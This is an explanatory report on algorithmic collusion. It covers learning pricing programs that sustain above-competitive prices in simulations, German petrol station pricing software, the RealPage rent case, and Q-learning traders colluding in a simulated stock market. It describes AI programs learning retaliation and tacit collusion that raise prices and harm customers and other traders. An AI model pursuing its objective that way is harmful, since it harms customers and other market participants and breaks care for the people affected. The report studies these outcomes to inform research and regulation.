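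Studies of real sellers, such as German petrol stations, can show that prices rose but usually not why. In a simulation, researchers can read the programs' strategies directly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of simple learning programs compete on price. The programs consistently settled on prices well above the competitive level. Other researchers have reproduced the high prices but disagree about what keeps them high.

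### Two sellers and 15 prices

Each program sells one product, similar but not identical to its rival's. Both set their prices at the same moment, and customers then respond according to a standard demand formula:

units sold = e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *r*)/0.25))

where *p* is the seller's own price and *r* is the rival's. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so a seller's profit is (*p* − 1) times the units it sells. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of the experiment, give the profits in some important cases.

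| Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

When both sellers charge 1.473, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone, which is what economists mean by competition here. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.925 for each and earn 51% more on each. But if two separate sellers both charge 1.925, either can earn even more for one period by undercutting the other.

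The programs have no access to the demand formula. Each chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, based only on the two prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs, so a program's strategy is a list of 225 prices, one to charge after each pair.

The programs find their strategies by Q-learning. Each keeps a table of 3,375 estimates, one for the long-run value of charging each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 pairs. After every period it updates the one estimate it has just used:

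new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next period)

In the main experiment the learning rate, *α*, is 0.15. The discount factor, *δ*, is 0.95, so a profit of 1 in the next period is worth 0.95 now. Suppose a program's estimate for some price is 6.00. It charges that price, earns 0.32, and reaches a situation where its highest estimate for any price is 6.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

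A program that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never try most of the others. In period *t*, each program therefore picks a price at random with probability e^(−*βt*), where *β* is 0.000004. This probability starts at 100%, falls to 50% after about 173,000 periods, and is under 2% after a million.

### How high the prices went

Calvano and colleagues ran the main experiment 1,000 times. They treated a run as finished once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. Depending on the amount of exploration, this took from about 400,000 periods to several million. They then measured

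profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0% is competition and 100% is a perfect cartel. The average was 85%, which means the sellers earned about 44% more than under competition. Other values of *α* and *β* gave 70% to 90%. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and to 70% when the programs could choose among 100 prices instead of 15.

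These researchers count high prices as collusion only if the sellers also have a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. Without such a scheme, the sellers might simply be missing a chance to earn more by undercutting.

They tested this by removing either memory or patience, since such a scheme needs both. A program without memory can't punish a rival, and one that gives little weight to future profits has little to lose from being punished. Without memory, the profit gain was only slightly larger than the gain of up to 12% that the coarse price list could produce by itself. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, it was 16%. Memory and patience helped to keep prices high, but these results don't show how.

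### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. After that, both programs followed the strategies they had learned.

When one program was forced to cut its price in runs where both had been charging 1.78, the other responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. The first program usually kept its price low too, and both then raised their prices back, typically within five to seven periods. The forced cut left the first program worse off in more than 95% of cases.

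A short punishment can be enough to deter undercutting. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 a period when both keep prices high and 6 when they compete. A seller who undercuts earns 14 for one period, then 6 in each of the next two periods while both compete, before prices recover. That seller earns 26 over the three periods, compared with 30 from keeping its price high.

| Period | Keep the price high | Undercut once | Difference, discounted at 0.95 |
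|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 14 | +4.00 |
| Next | 10 | 6 | −3.80 |
| After that | 10 | 6 | −3.61 |
| Later | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−3.41** |

The seller gains 4 by undercutting and loses about 7.4 over two periods of punishment. A single period would cost it only 3.8, so undercutting would be slightly profitable. Two periods are enough to deter undercutting whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62. At a discount factor of 0.35, even permanent competition would cost the seller only about 2.2, which is too little to deter undercutting.

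### Missed opportunities

A pricing program might keep its price high because undercutting brings retaliation, or because it has failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable. Customers pay too much either way, but the two explanations lead to opposite predictions about better software. More capable programs could collude faster and more reliably if the threat of retaliation is keeping prices high, but they should discover that undercutting is profitable and bring prices down if the cause is a failure to learn.

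A Q-learning program can easily miss a chance to profit from a lower price. Suppose it tries a lower price in a period when its rival happens to charge even less. It sells little, so it lowers its estimate of how profitable that price is. If the rival later raises its price, the lower price would be profitable, but the program doesn't update its estimate until it tries that price again, which it rarely does late in training.

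Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared this one-at-a-time (asynchronous) updating with synchronous updating, in which a program also calculates what it would have earned at every other price. In their simple market, synchronous updating could lead to competitive prices and asynchronous updating to near-monopoly prices. They found this even when collusion couldn't have been a rational strategy, because the programs had no memory or were designed to maximize only current profits.

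In their 2023 paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin reached a similar conclusion by studying programs that operate batteries. They argued that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than from sophisticated algorithms, and that a regulator could prevent it by intervening in the learning process. In a later talk, Lambin said that prices in this literature are high because the programs learn at the same time, and that the apparent punishments are spurious.

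Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* that much depends on how the programs explore. Asker and colleagues had started all the estimates far too high. A program then tries one price after another because each does worse than its estimate, and it stops exploring once the estimates have fallen to realistic levels. The 2020 experiment used random exploration instead.

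The reply tested both methods in the same market, where each unit cost 1 and customers would pay up to 2. Programs without memory that explored at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Those that began with inflated estimates settled on much higher prices. Programs with memory that explored at random reached high prices only if the discount factor was large enough.

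This is a good answer to the claim that Q-learning raises prices whether or not collusion makes sense. Even so, a technical choice about exploration can determine whether programs without memory compete. The answer also doesn't settle whether the strategies that patient programs learn really work as punishments.

### What a price war can hide

Den Boer and colleagues examined this with a version of the experiment with just two prices, 1.473 and 1.925. This version has only 256 possible pairs of strategies, so they could check every one. In an equilibrium, neither seller can gain by switching strategies. The table shows where 1,000 runs ended up.

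| Final strategies | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both always charge the low price | 3.6% |
| Both charge the high price until someone undercuts, then the low price forever | 2.4% |
| Both charge the high price if their last prices matched, otherwise the low price | 41% |
| Anything else (not an equilibrium) | 53% |

Only the middle two rows, about 43% of runs, combine an equilibrium with punishment. But by the end both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing came from strategies that at least one seller could have improved on.

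They also showed that a forced price cut can look like it triggers punishment when the strategies aren't collusive. Suppose the two sellers have learned these rules:

| Last prices (seller A, seller B) | A's next price | B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High |
| Low, high | Low | Low |
| Low, low | High | High |
| High, low | High | High |

If researchers force A to undercut, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses money overall, just as in the 2020 experiment. But these rules don't deter B from undercutting, because A would keep charging the high price even if B undercut in every period.

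The 2020 experiment also included a check that would have caught this example. In about half the runs, each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's at the prices they normally charged, and on average the programs fell only 0.2% short of the best reply. The example therefore shows that a price war alone is weak evidence, but not that the 2020 programs used such rules.

Den Boer and colleagues' objection that collusion pays off too late is harder to answer. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the total the programs are designed to maximize, and collusion becomes profitable hundreds of thousands of periods later. During the first 165 periods the programs set almost every price at random, and they earn more than under competition only because 13 of the 15 prices on their list are above the competitive price. When the list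 was centred on the competitive price, random pricing earned 22% less than competition.

A firm would therefore have little reason to choose this software for its collusive profits. Den Boer and colleagues also found that a firm could earn more against a Q-learning rival by using Exp3, a standard method that gradually favours prices that have earned well. With a discount factor of 0.9999, switching from Q-learning to Exp3 raised a firm's profit gain over the relevant period from 49% to 62% and left the rival with 26%. But at the end of that period, the Q-learning program was still picking more than 70% of its prices at random. The comparison therefore shows that Q-learning loses profit while it learns, but it doesn't show that a rival could break up an established price.

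The final version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026) concludes that Q-learning can learn to collude "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". Firms could try to get around this by training their programs in advance, but Calvano and colleagues found that most of the coordination was specific to the pair of programs that had trained together. When they matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Most of the loss was recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that still took tens of thousands of periods.

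### High prices without threats

Programs can also keep prices high without being able to punish each other. Banchio and Mantegazza, whose work Calvano and colleagues summarize, studied programs that have no memory and choose between cooperating and defecting.

The profits from the earlier example show roughly how this works. When both programs charge the low price, each earns 6, and its estimate for that price soon falls. Once that estimate drops below the one for the high price, both programs switch and earn 10. Eventually one of them tries the low price again, earns 14 and raises its estimate for that price, and the cycle restarts. The programs' estimates rise and fall together because each depends on what both programs do. This is still a failure to learn, because the programs learn to defect when they explore more.

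Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can be high even when both sellers pursue their own profit competently. In their model, one seller uses any learning method that does about as well in the long run as the best fixed price would have done. The other seller chooses its prices knowing this. It can draw them at random from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on what the first seller charges, so it can't threaten to retaliate against price cuts, and prices still end up close to a monopolist's.

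High prices may therefore have causes other than threats and incompetence, and a rule that banned retaliatory pricing software wouldn't necessarily lower them. Some researchers avoid the problem by defining collusion more broadly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, whatever sustains them.

### Testing the finished strategies

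In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the most thorough attempt to tell these explanations apart, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market, with 15 prices. They then froze the programs' strategies by switching off learning, which let them calculate exactly how each program would respond to anything its rival did.

| Test | What to expect if retaliation keeps prices high | Result |
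|---|---|---|
| Force a one-period price cut | The cut doesn't pay | It didn't pay in 92% of pairs |
| Force a one-period price rise | The rival might or might not cut its price | The rival cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| Face a rival that punishes any cut forever | The program keeps its price high | 77% of programs undercut within four periods |
| Calculate the best possible plan against the partner | No plan beats the usual prices | The best plan earned 17.5% more on average |

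The first result confirms the original finding. The second, which Epivent and Lambin had already reported, seems odd because a seller has no obvious reason to punish a rival for raising its price. But a valid punishment strategy can treat any departure from the usual prices as a breach. Calvano and colleagues called the behaviour puzzling but still counted it as genuine collusion.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that in 89% of pairs of programs, all 225 possible pairs of prices eventually led back to the same long-run prices. Prices in those pairs would therefore have recovered after any disturbance, so a recovery after a price cut is weak evidence of punishment. In the 2020 experiment, both programs cut their prices further after a small forced cut, and its designers argued that a merely mechanical return to long-run prices would be unlikely to produce further cuts. But the programs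 also went through a spell of low prices after a forced rise, when there was no undercutting to punish.

The test against a harsh punisher is less fair, because the programs had never faced such a rival and couldn't adapt to it with learning switched off. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs with unfamiliar partners, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. But people who collude also need to agree on a price, so a failure to coordinate with a new partner doesn't show that the original partners had no punishment strategy.

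The best-plan test comes closest to the definition of collusion, which requires that undercutting be unprofitable. After a forced cut, a program returns to its learned strategy, which often sets low prices for a while. A better plan would choose each later price according to how the partner will respond. With such a plan, undercutting would have been profitable for at least one program in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. The earlier check missed this because, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, it considered only one price change at a time.

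The test is also demanding, because a rival could find the best plan only by reading the partner's strategy or spending a long time learning it. More training seems to reduce the gain from that plan. When the researchers trained five pairs by the 2020 experiment's own stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%.

Retaliation does seem to help keep prices high, since it makes the simplest form of undercutting unprofitable. But it can't fully explain the high prices if most programs could earn more with a better plan. They don't find that plan because they have stopped experimenting by the time prices settle. The programs could have learned proper punishment, since punishment strategies that the researchers wrote by hand fit into the same table and worked.

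### Stronger learners

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Q-learning's slowness alone would rule it out for many of them. If sellers changed their prices once an hour, a million periods of learning would take 114 years. In financial markets, where programs trade much faster, the same number of periods could pass in days.

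In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), Frick tested actor-critic programs, a more advanced method that learns a pricing rule and an estimate of its value at the same time. These programs can improve many decisions from one experience, whereas Q-learning updates a single cell of its table. In some runs in the 2020 market, they learned collusive prices much faster than the Q-learning programs had, and each program's strategy was a best response to the other's.

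That weakens the argument that learning to collude must take too long to matter. It is also better evidence of strategy than a price war alone, because a program already playing its best response couldn't earn more by playing differently. But only some of the runs ended this way.

Other experiments suggest that better learning can bring prices down. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov argue in *Collusion by mistake* that more capable software may in some situations solve the problem rather than make it worse. In their simulations, some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the ones that appeared to collude. This fits the result of the best-plan test, where a better learner could have made more profit.

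Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, describe collusive strategies among learning agents that sell a limited stock, as airlines do with seats. An algorithm's capability doesn't by itself determine whether it colludes. A program that learns quickly may discover that undercutting is profitable against a naive rival but not against one that learns equally quickly and responds.

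### Nobody told the programs to collude

The designers set each program to maximize its own profit, and the programs learned to charge high prices. The designers never told them to cooperate, but they did choose the list of prices, the programs' memory and the exploration schedule, all of which affected the outcome. They also gave both sellers the same software.

High prices served the programs' objective in that both sellers earned more per period than they would have under competition. The dispute is over whether each program could have done better. The answer makes little difference to customers. The objective left out their interests, so it was misspecified from the public's point of view, even if the programs arrived at high prices through poor learning.

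High prices would not help a program whose goal is to sell as many units as possible. Rewarding cooperation and punishing its absence is a more general tactic, because it can help agents with many different goals when they interact repeatedly. If programs with different goals all learned this tactic, that would be some evidence for instrumental convergence. But all the sellers in these experiments had profit as their goal, and it is uncertain how many learned to punish at all.

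If sellers using these programs changed prices daily, a regulator who forced one of them to cut its price for a day would see the old, high price return within a week or so. But the programs responded in much the same way to a forced price rise, and they had no way to stop anyone from retraining them or giving them new partners, so the return to high prices need not mean that they resisted correction.

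## Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations are a real market, and their prices are public to the minute. But outsiders don't know which stations use pricing software or how it works, whereas researchers could read every program's strategy in the invented markets of the simulations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred from the prices which stations had probably adopted such software. They found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it.

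### Finding the adopters

Since 2013, German stations have had to report each price change to a government unit almost immediately, and apps pass the new prices on to drivers. The government hoped this would increase competition, but the reports also let a pricing program track every rival's prices. Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft uses prices from about 16,000 stations between January 2016 and December 2018. After tax and the regional wholesale price, the average station kept 8.3 cents a litre.

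Trade publications reported that AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain how the final version of the study looked for its arrival. For each station, the team searched for a sudden, lasting change in four habits:

- how often it changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices
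- how strongly it reacted to local weather

For each of a station's pricing habits, a statistical test compared behaviour before and after each week to find the week with the clearest break. A station counted as an adopter of pricing software if the clearest breaks in at least two habits fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

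The changes were fairly modest. In the 2021 draft, stations with a break in how often they changed prices went from about six changes a day to nine. Those with a break in response time took an average of 54 minutes to respond to a nearby rival, down from 63.

### What happened to margins

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-managed station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts the software but shouldn't otherwise affect its margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology or train staff to use it. This isolates the part of a station's adoption explained by its brand.

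The result depends heavily on using the instrument. In the 2021 draft, the comparison without it showed almost no effect on margins, while the comparison with it showed a 9% increase.

Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper reported an average increase of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted. According to Clark and Ershov, the final version puts the average increase at roughly 15%, and at almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted. The 2020 figures still circulate, for example in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). MSI's notice of a 2024 talk by Ershov gives a different figure, 30%, for markets with two or three stations.

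The 2021 draft defines a market as a postal code. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals for its estimates.

| Who adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The only station in the market | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| A station with competitors | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| One of two stations (market average) | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| Both of two stations (market average) | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

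The ranges in the first two rows overlap too much to show on their own that competition matters. The last two rows are stronger evidence, but the final row is based on only about 100 markets, and its range is an increase of about 10% to about 66%.

### Why the delay suggests learning

Margins didn't jump when the second station adopted. The 2021 draft follows the two-station markets over time.

| Time since both adopted | Margin, cents per litre | Chance of answering a price cut with a cut within five minutes | Chance that the usually dearer station is cheaper that day |
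|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | +6 points | −3 points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | +8 points | −6 points |
| Over a year | +3.9 | +23 points | −21 points |

Only the last margin figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Assad and colleagues think the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable when the other station follows within minutes. Stations became quicker to follow a rival's price cuts but not its price rises, which fits this explanation. If the software had been bad at competing, or had come with a rule to charge more, margins should have risen straight away.

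The estimates are rough, though. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about 10% of days, so that share can't actually have fallen by 21 points. The data end in December 2018, so the last row includes only markets where both stations had adopted by the end of 2017, and those early adopters may have differed from the rest.

People can be slow to raise prices too. Assad and colleagues point out that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to do so. They also compare the stations' delay to the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, where profits barely changed for the first 500,000 periods, which would be at least a year if each period lasted a few minutes. But a station that changes its price nine times a day makes only about 3,300 changes a year, so the comparison holds only if the software also learns from the many moments when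 it leaves the price alone.

It is unclear whether the software could learn in this way. The Danish vendor a2i Systems has published only an outline of its method, though other vendors disclose even less. In the outline, a neural network predicts outcomes from prices, sales, traffic and other conditions, and there is no mention of experimenting with prices. Assad and colleagues say the method looks closer to passive learning from past data, which can't lead to collusion if the program only picks the best price for the moment.

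### Who was really using the software

Some of the supposed adopters may not have had AI software at all. If these mistakes were random, they would make the effect look smaller by mixing adopters with non-adopters. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. In the 2021 draft, 12,919 of the 13,022 stations tested had a significant break in how often they changed prices, so a break in that measure alone is little evidence that a station adopted the software.

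If the headquarters of two brands told their stations to watch rivals more closely and stop undercutting them, the stations' habits would change at about the same time, and the method could label them adopters. The instrument wouldn't help, because it is calculated from the same breaks at the brand's other stations. As a check, the researchers used local broadband quality as a different instrument and found a somewhat larger average effect. But the broadband data couldn't distinguish two stations in the same postal code, so this check doesn't cover the most important result.

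Even if both stations did use the software, they may have bought it from the same company. A vendor that sets prices for both could collect data from each and keep them from undercutting each other, without two programs having to learn to cooperate. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, writes that a2i's software "was widely adopted in Germany". But a2i, which had advertised in a German trade magazine, told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the country. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to carry out a census of pricing software, which would at least show who uses which product.

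### Higher prices from speed alone

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) offer an explanation for higher prices that requires neither collusion nor learning. They observed that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, this behavior can raise prices even when every seller competes as well as it can.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two sellers have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. In the first row, they set prices at the same time. In the second, the fast seller always sees the slow seller's price and then sets the price that earns it the most profit.

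| Timing | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same time | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Fast seller responds | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

The slow seller knows that if it charges more, the fast one will raise its price a little too, so a higher price is worthwhile. Both sellers earn more and customers pay more, although neither seller has threatened or punished the other.

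The fast seller is also the cheaper one, so its software can look good for customers. MacKay and Brown (2021) made this point in a letter to Britain's competition authority, and noted that the vendor Repricer.com charged $249 a month to respond to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly repricing. But Brown and MacKay's *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025) shows that if the fast firm can also commit to its pricing rule for several periods, it can raise prices substantially by itself, even when its rival cares only about short-run profit.

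On this theory, prices in a German market should have risen when only one of its two stations adopted the software. Assad and colleagues found no such increase and concluded that the theory doesn't fit German petrol. That seems right for differences in speed. It's less clear that they ruled out the related possibility that both stations installed software with a simple rule for reacting to the other's price.

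### Other markets and newer studies

In online retail, people do write such rules. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce, finds that firms cut their prices by about 17% when they start using repricing tools. Vendors then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to encourage competitors to raise theirs, and competitors often do. A researcher who saw only the prices might conclude that a program had learned to collude after a price war.

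*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found evidence that prices may be lower where algorithms set both prices and advertising bids. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found little collusion in a laboratory experiment where people could choose whether to use the algorithm.

By early 2026, German petrol stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day, according to *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026). The government then tried to slow these changes by restricting price increases. The study compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the restriction. DICE, one of the two institutes behind the study, reports that profit margins rose significantly, particularly on petrol. The period was short, a war was disrupting oil markets, and the study didn't test pricing software directly. Still, the result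 is a reason not to assume that slower repricing would bring margins back down.

### RealPage and apartment rents

The American case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, is often mentioned alongside the German study, but it mainly concerned the data people had put into the software. ProPublica reported in 2022 that RealPage was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behaviour. The Department of Justice later sued, accusing the company of using confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. It also objected to features that limited rent decreases.

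The landlords are accused of giving their private data to the same company, whose software used it to advise all of them. If this is true, they didn't need programs that could learn to cooperate. At the German stations, the prices were public, and nobody has shown that competitors shared anything else.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. It pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The main terms are:

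- The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and may train only on such data that is at least 12 months old.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that restrict rent decreases or align prices between competitors.
- A court-appointed monitor checks that it complies.
- RealPage must help the government in its case against landlords that used the software.

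A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The government had also sued six large landlords, some of which have settled. The same court entered a final judgment for one of them, LivCor, around the start of July (Mealey's, 2026). A few days later, a Department of Justice filing (2026) set out terms for another.

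These terms cover data and design features, which a monitor can inspect. They would do little about two separate programs that had learned from public prices not to undercut each other.

### The five questions at the petrol pump

The German software was probably optimizing, since vendors said it used machine learning to maximize profits. It's much harder to tell whether a learning process found the higher prices or a vendor or a brand's headquarters chose them. At least one vendor advertised that its software would help stations avoid price wars, so high margins may have been part of the design. In the RealPage case, people chose the data and the features.

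Higher margins served the stations' objective but hurt drivers. If the software raised margins, its objective was misspecified from the public's point of view, whether a person or the software devised the tactic. There is no sign that any program resisted correction, and station owners could change the software's goals.

Some owners could tell the software to protect their market share instead of maximizing profit. If programs with these different goals had all learned to answer every price cut within minutes, that would be modest evidence that the tactic is useful for more than one goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. But one vendor said that 80% to 90% of owners left the default settings alone, and Assad and colleagues had no record of which settings the others chose.

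## AI traders that learn to collude in a simulated stock market

Tacit collusion is difficult for human stock traders, the economist Yan Ji explains in HKUST Business School Magazine, because they can't tell whether a particular rival has stopped colluding. A petrol station can see its rival's price within minutes, but a trader usually sees only the price that everyone's orders produce together. Each trader can also earn more for a while by trading more than the others.

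Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs face the same difficulty. They used Q-learning, as Calvano and colleagues had for pricing programs. The simulated traders earned profits above the competitive level in two ways. They retaliated against aggressive trades when there was little random trading. When there was a lot of random trading, they all made the same mistake, and it raised their profits.

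### Why informed traders hold back

The simulated market extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period the participants trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, and learn at the end what it pays. There are four groups:

- Informed traders know the payoff in advance and decide how much to buy or sell. The learning programs take this role.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
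- Long-term investors know only the average payoff. They buy when the price is below it and sell when the price is above it.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and noise orders but not who sent them. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and, to a lesser degree, stays close to the asset's value.

Suppose an option will pay $112, but only two informed traders know this and everyone else expects $100. Every 100 units the two traders buy raises the price by $1. The table leaves out noise traders.

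| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |
| 350 | 350 | $107.00 | $1,750 | $1,750 |

The first row shows the competitive outcome, where neither trader can gain by changing only its own order. Even here, both limit their orders, because buying 1,200 units between them would raise the price to $112 and make their information worthless.

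In the second row they trade as a cartel would, buying less, paying less for each unit and earning more. The third row shows the incentive to break from the cartel. A can earn an extra $225 by buying 450 units while B sticks to 300.

### Profits and market quality

Each program chose among 15 order sizes based on the current payoff, the previous payoff and the previous price, so it had 46,500 estimates to learn. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and treated a run as finished when no program's strategy had changed for a million periods. Runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

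With two trading programs and little noise (the last row of the table), the average profit was about 75% of the way from competition to a perfect cartel. The programs earned only about 10% more than under competition, because even a perfect cartel of two would have earned only 12.5% more. Calvano's pricing programs earned about 44% more than under competition.

As Dou and colleagues increased the noise, the extra profit shrank and then grew again. The table gives average results for markets with many long-term investors. Profits are in the model's own units.

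| Typical noise order | Each program's profit | Long-term investors' result | Noise traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| 100 units | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 units | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

The market maker roughly broke even in all three. Long-term investors lost most when noise was low, because the programs had almost nobody else to trade against.

Collusion also leaves the rest of the market with less information from the price. In the option example, competing traders move the price two-thirds of the way to the true payoff, a cartel moves it halfway, and traders earning the programs' level of profit move it 58% of the way. Dou and colleagues found that more collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid, whichever way the programs came to collude.

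### How retaliation emerges

Economists have long known that sellers who can't see each other's actions could still collude by following a rule called a price trigger. The sellers hold back from competing while the price looks normal, and compete hard for a while if it moves too far. This sometimes sets off a price war when nobody has cheated, because bad luck can also move the price.

A Q-learning program can't reason its way to this rule, since it has no model of its rivals. Dou and colleagues give an informal account of how training can produce it anyway:

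1. Early in training, all the programs trade at random. Large orders earn the most against random rivals, so the programs give them high estimates.
2. As exploration fades, all the programs place large orders. Profits fall, and so do the estimates for large orders.
3. After a period in which the price moved only moderately, the estimate for a small order eventually overtakes the one for a large order. The programs then trade cautiously, which keeps the next price move moderate and leads to more cautious trading.
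4. After a strong price move, large orders still have the highest estimate. The programs therefore trade aggressively, which works as a punishment.

This works only if a program can infer something about its rival's last order from the last price. In the option example, A's larger order raises the price from $106 to $107.50. A program can learn from that difference if noise traders rarely move the price by more than a few cents, but not if they often move it by $5.

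Retaliation was the main mechanism of collusion only when there was very little noise, with a typical noise order below about 2.7 units. By the model's formulas, a typical informed order in the same market was over 100 units. When a typical noise order was above about 20 units, nearly all the collusion came from the learning bias.

Dou and colleagues also proved that price triggers can't sustain collusion when there are few long-term investors. The market maker then pays more attention to what orders reveal about the asset. Informed traders have to be more cautious, and it becomes hard to tell from the price how they traded.

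The simulations are consistent with that explanation but test it only weakly. With the numbers used for "few" long-term investors, the pricing formula still gives the market maker's estimate of the asset's value a weight of only 0.4%. The larger change is that informed orders become about 100 times smaller, so the same amount of noise hides them much better.

### How bad luck teaches caution

In a noisy market, the programs avoid large orders because they have learned the wrong values for them. Suppose B buys 350 units of the option and A is choosing between 300 and 400. Noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell 500 units, which moves the price by $5.

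| Noise traders | A's profit from buying 300 | A's profit from buying 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 500 | $3,150 | $3,800 |
| Buy 500 | $150 | −$200 |
| **Average** | **$1,650** | **$1,800** |

Buying 400 is better on average, but its results vary more. After a run of bad luck, A's estimate for the larger order may fall below its estimate for the smaller one. A then stops placing the larger order, so it gets no new results to correct the low estimate. After a run of good luck, A keeps placing the larger order, and new results bring its estimate back down to the right level.

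Only the pessimistic mistakes last, and the program makes more of them about large orders because noise affects those orders more. It behaves as if it disliked risk, though nobody gave it that preference. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. When every program makes the same mistake, they all trade less and earn more. The paper's nicknames for the two mechanisms are "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

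### Telling the two apart

Experiments on pricing programs showed that a price war after a forced price cut is weak evidence of punishment. Dou and colleagues used several tests, which together are more convincing.

| Test | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Force one program to trade more for one period | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The rival doesn't respond |
| Move the price with an unexpected noise order | No response to a tiny order, a similar response to all larger ones | No response |
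| Make the programs more patient | Extra profit rises | Little change |
| Add more noise | Extra profit falls | Extra profit rises |

The second test is the most informative about the shape of the rule. It used orders of about 0.25%, 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% of the size of an average informed order. The programs responded about equally to the three largest, even though these differed in size by up to a factor of six. A trigger should produce this pattern, whereas a program that simply reacted to prices would react more to a larger move.

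When Dou and colleagues also removed the previous price from the programs' memory in the low-noise market, the extra profit fell to zero. This is good evidence that the programs were using the price to respond to each other.

They concede that the learned strategies don't fully meet the theoretical standard for a self-enforcing agreement. They checked small ("local") changes of strategy and found none that would be profitable. This test is less demanding than the best-plan test that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied to pricing programs.

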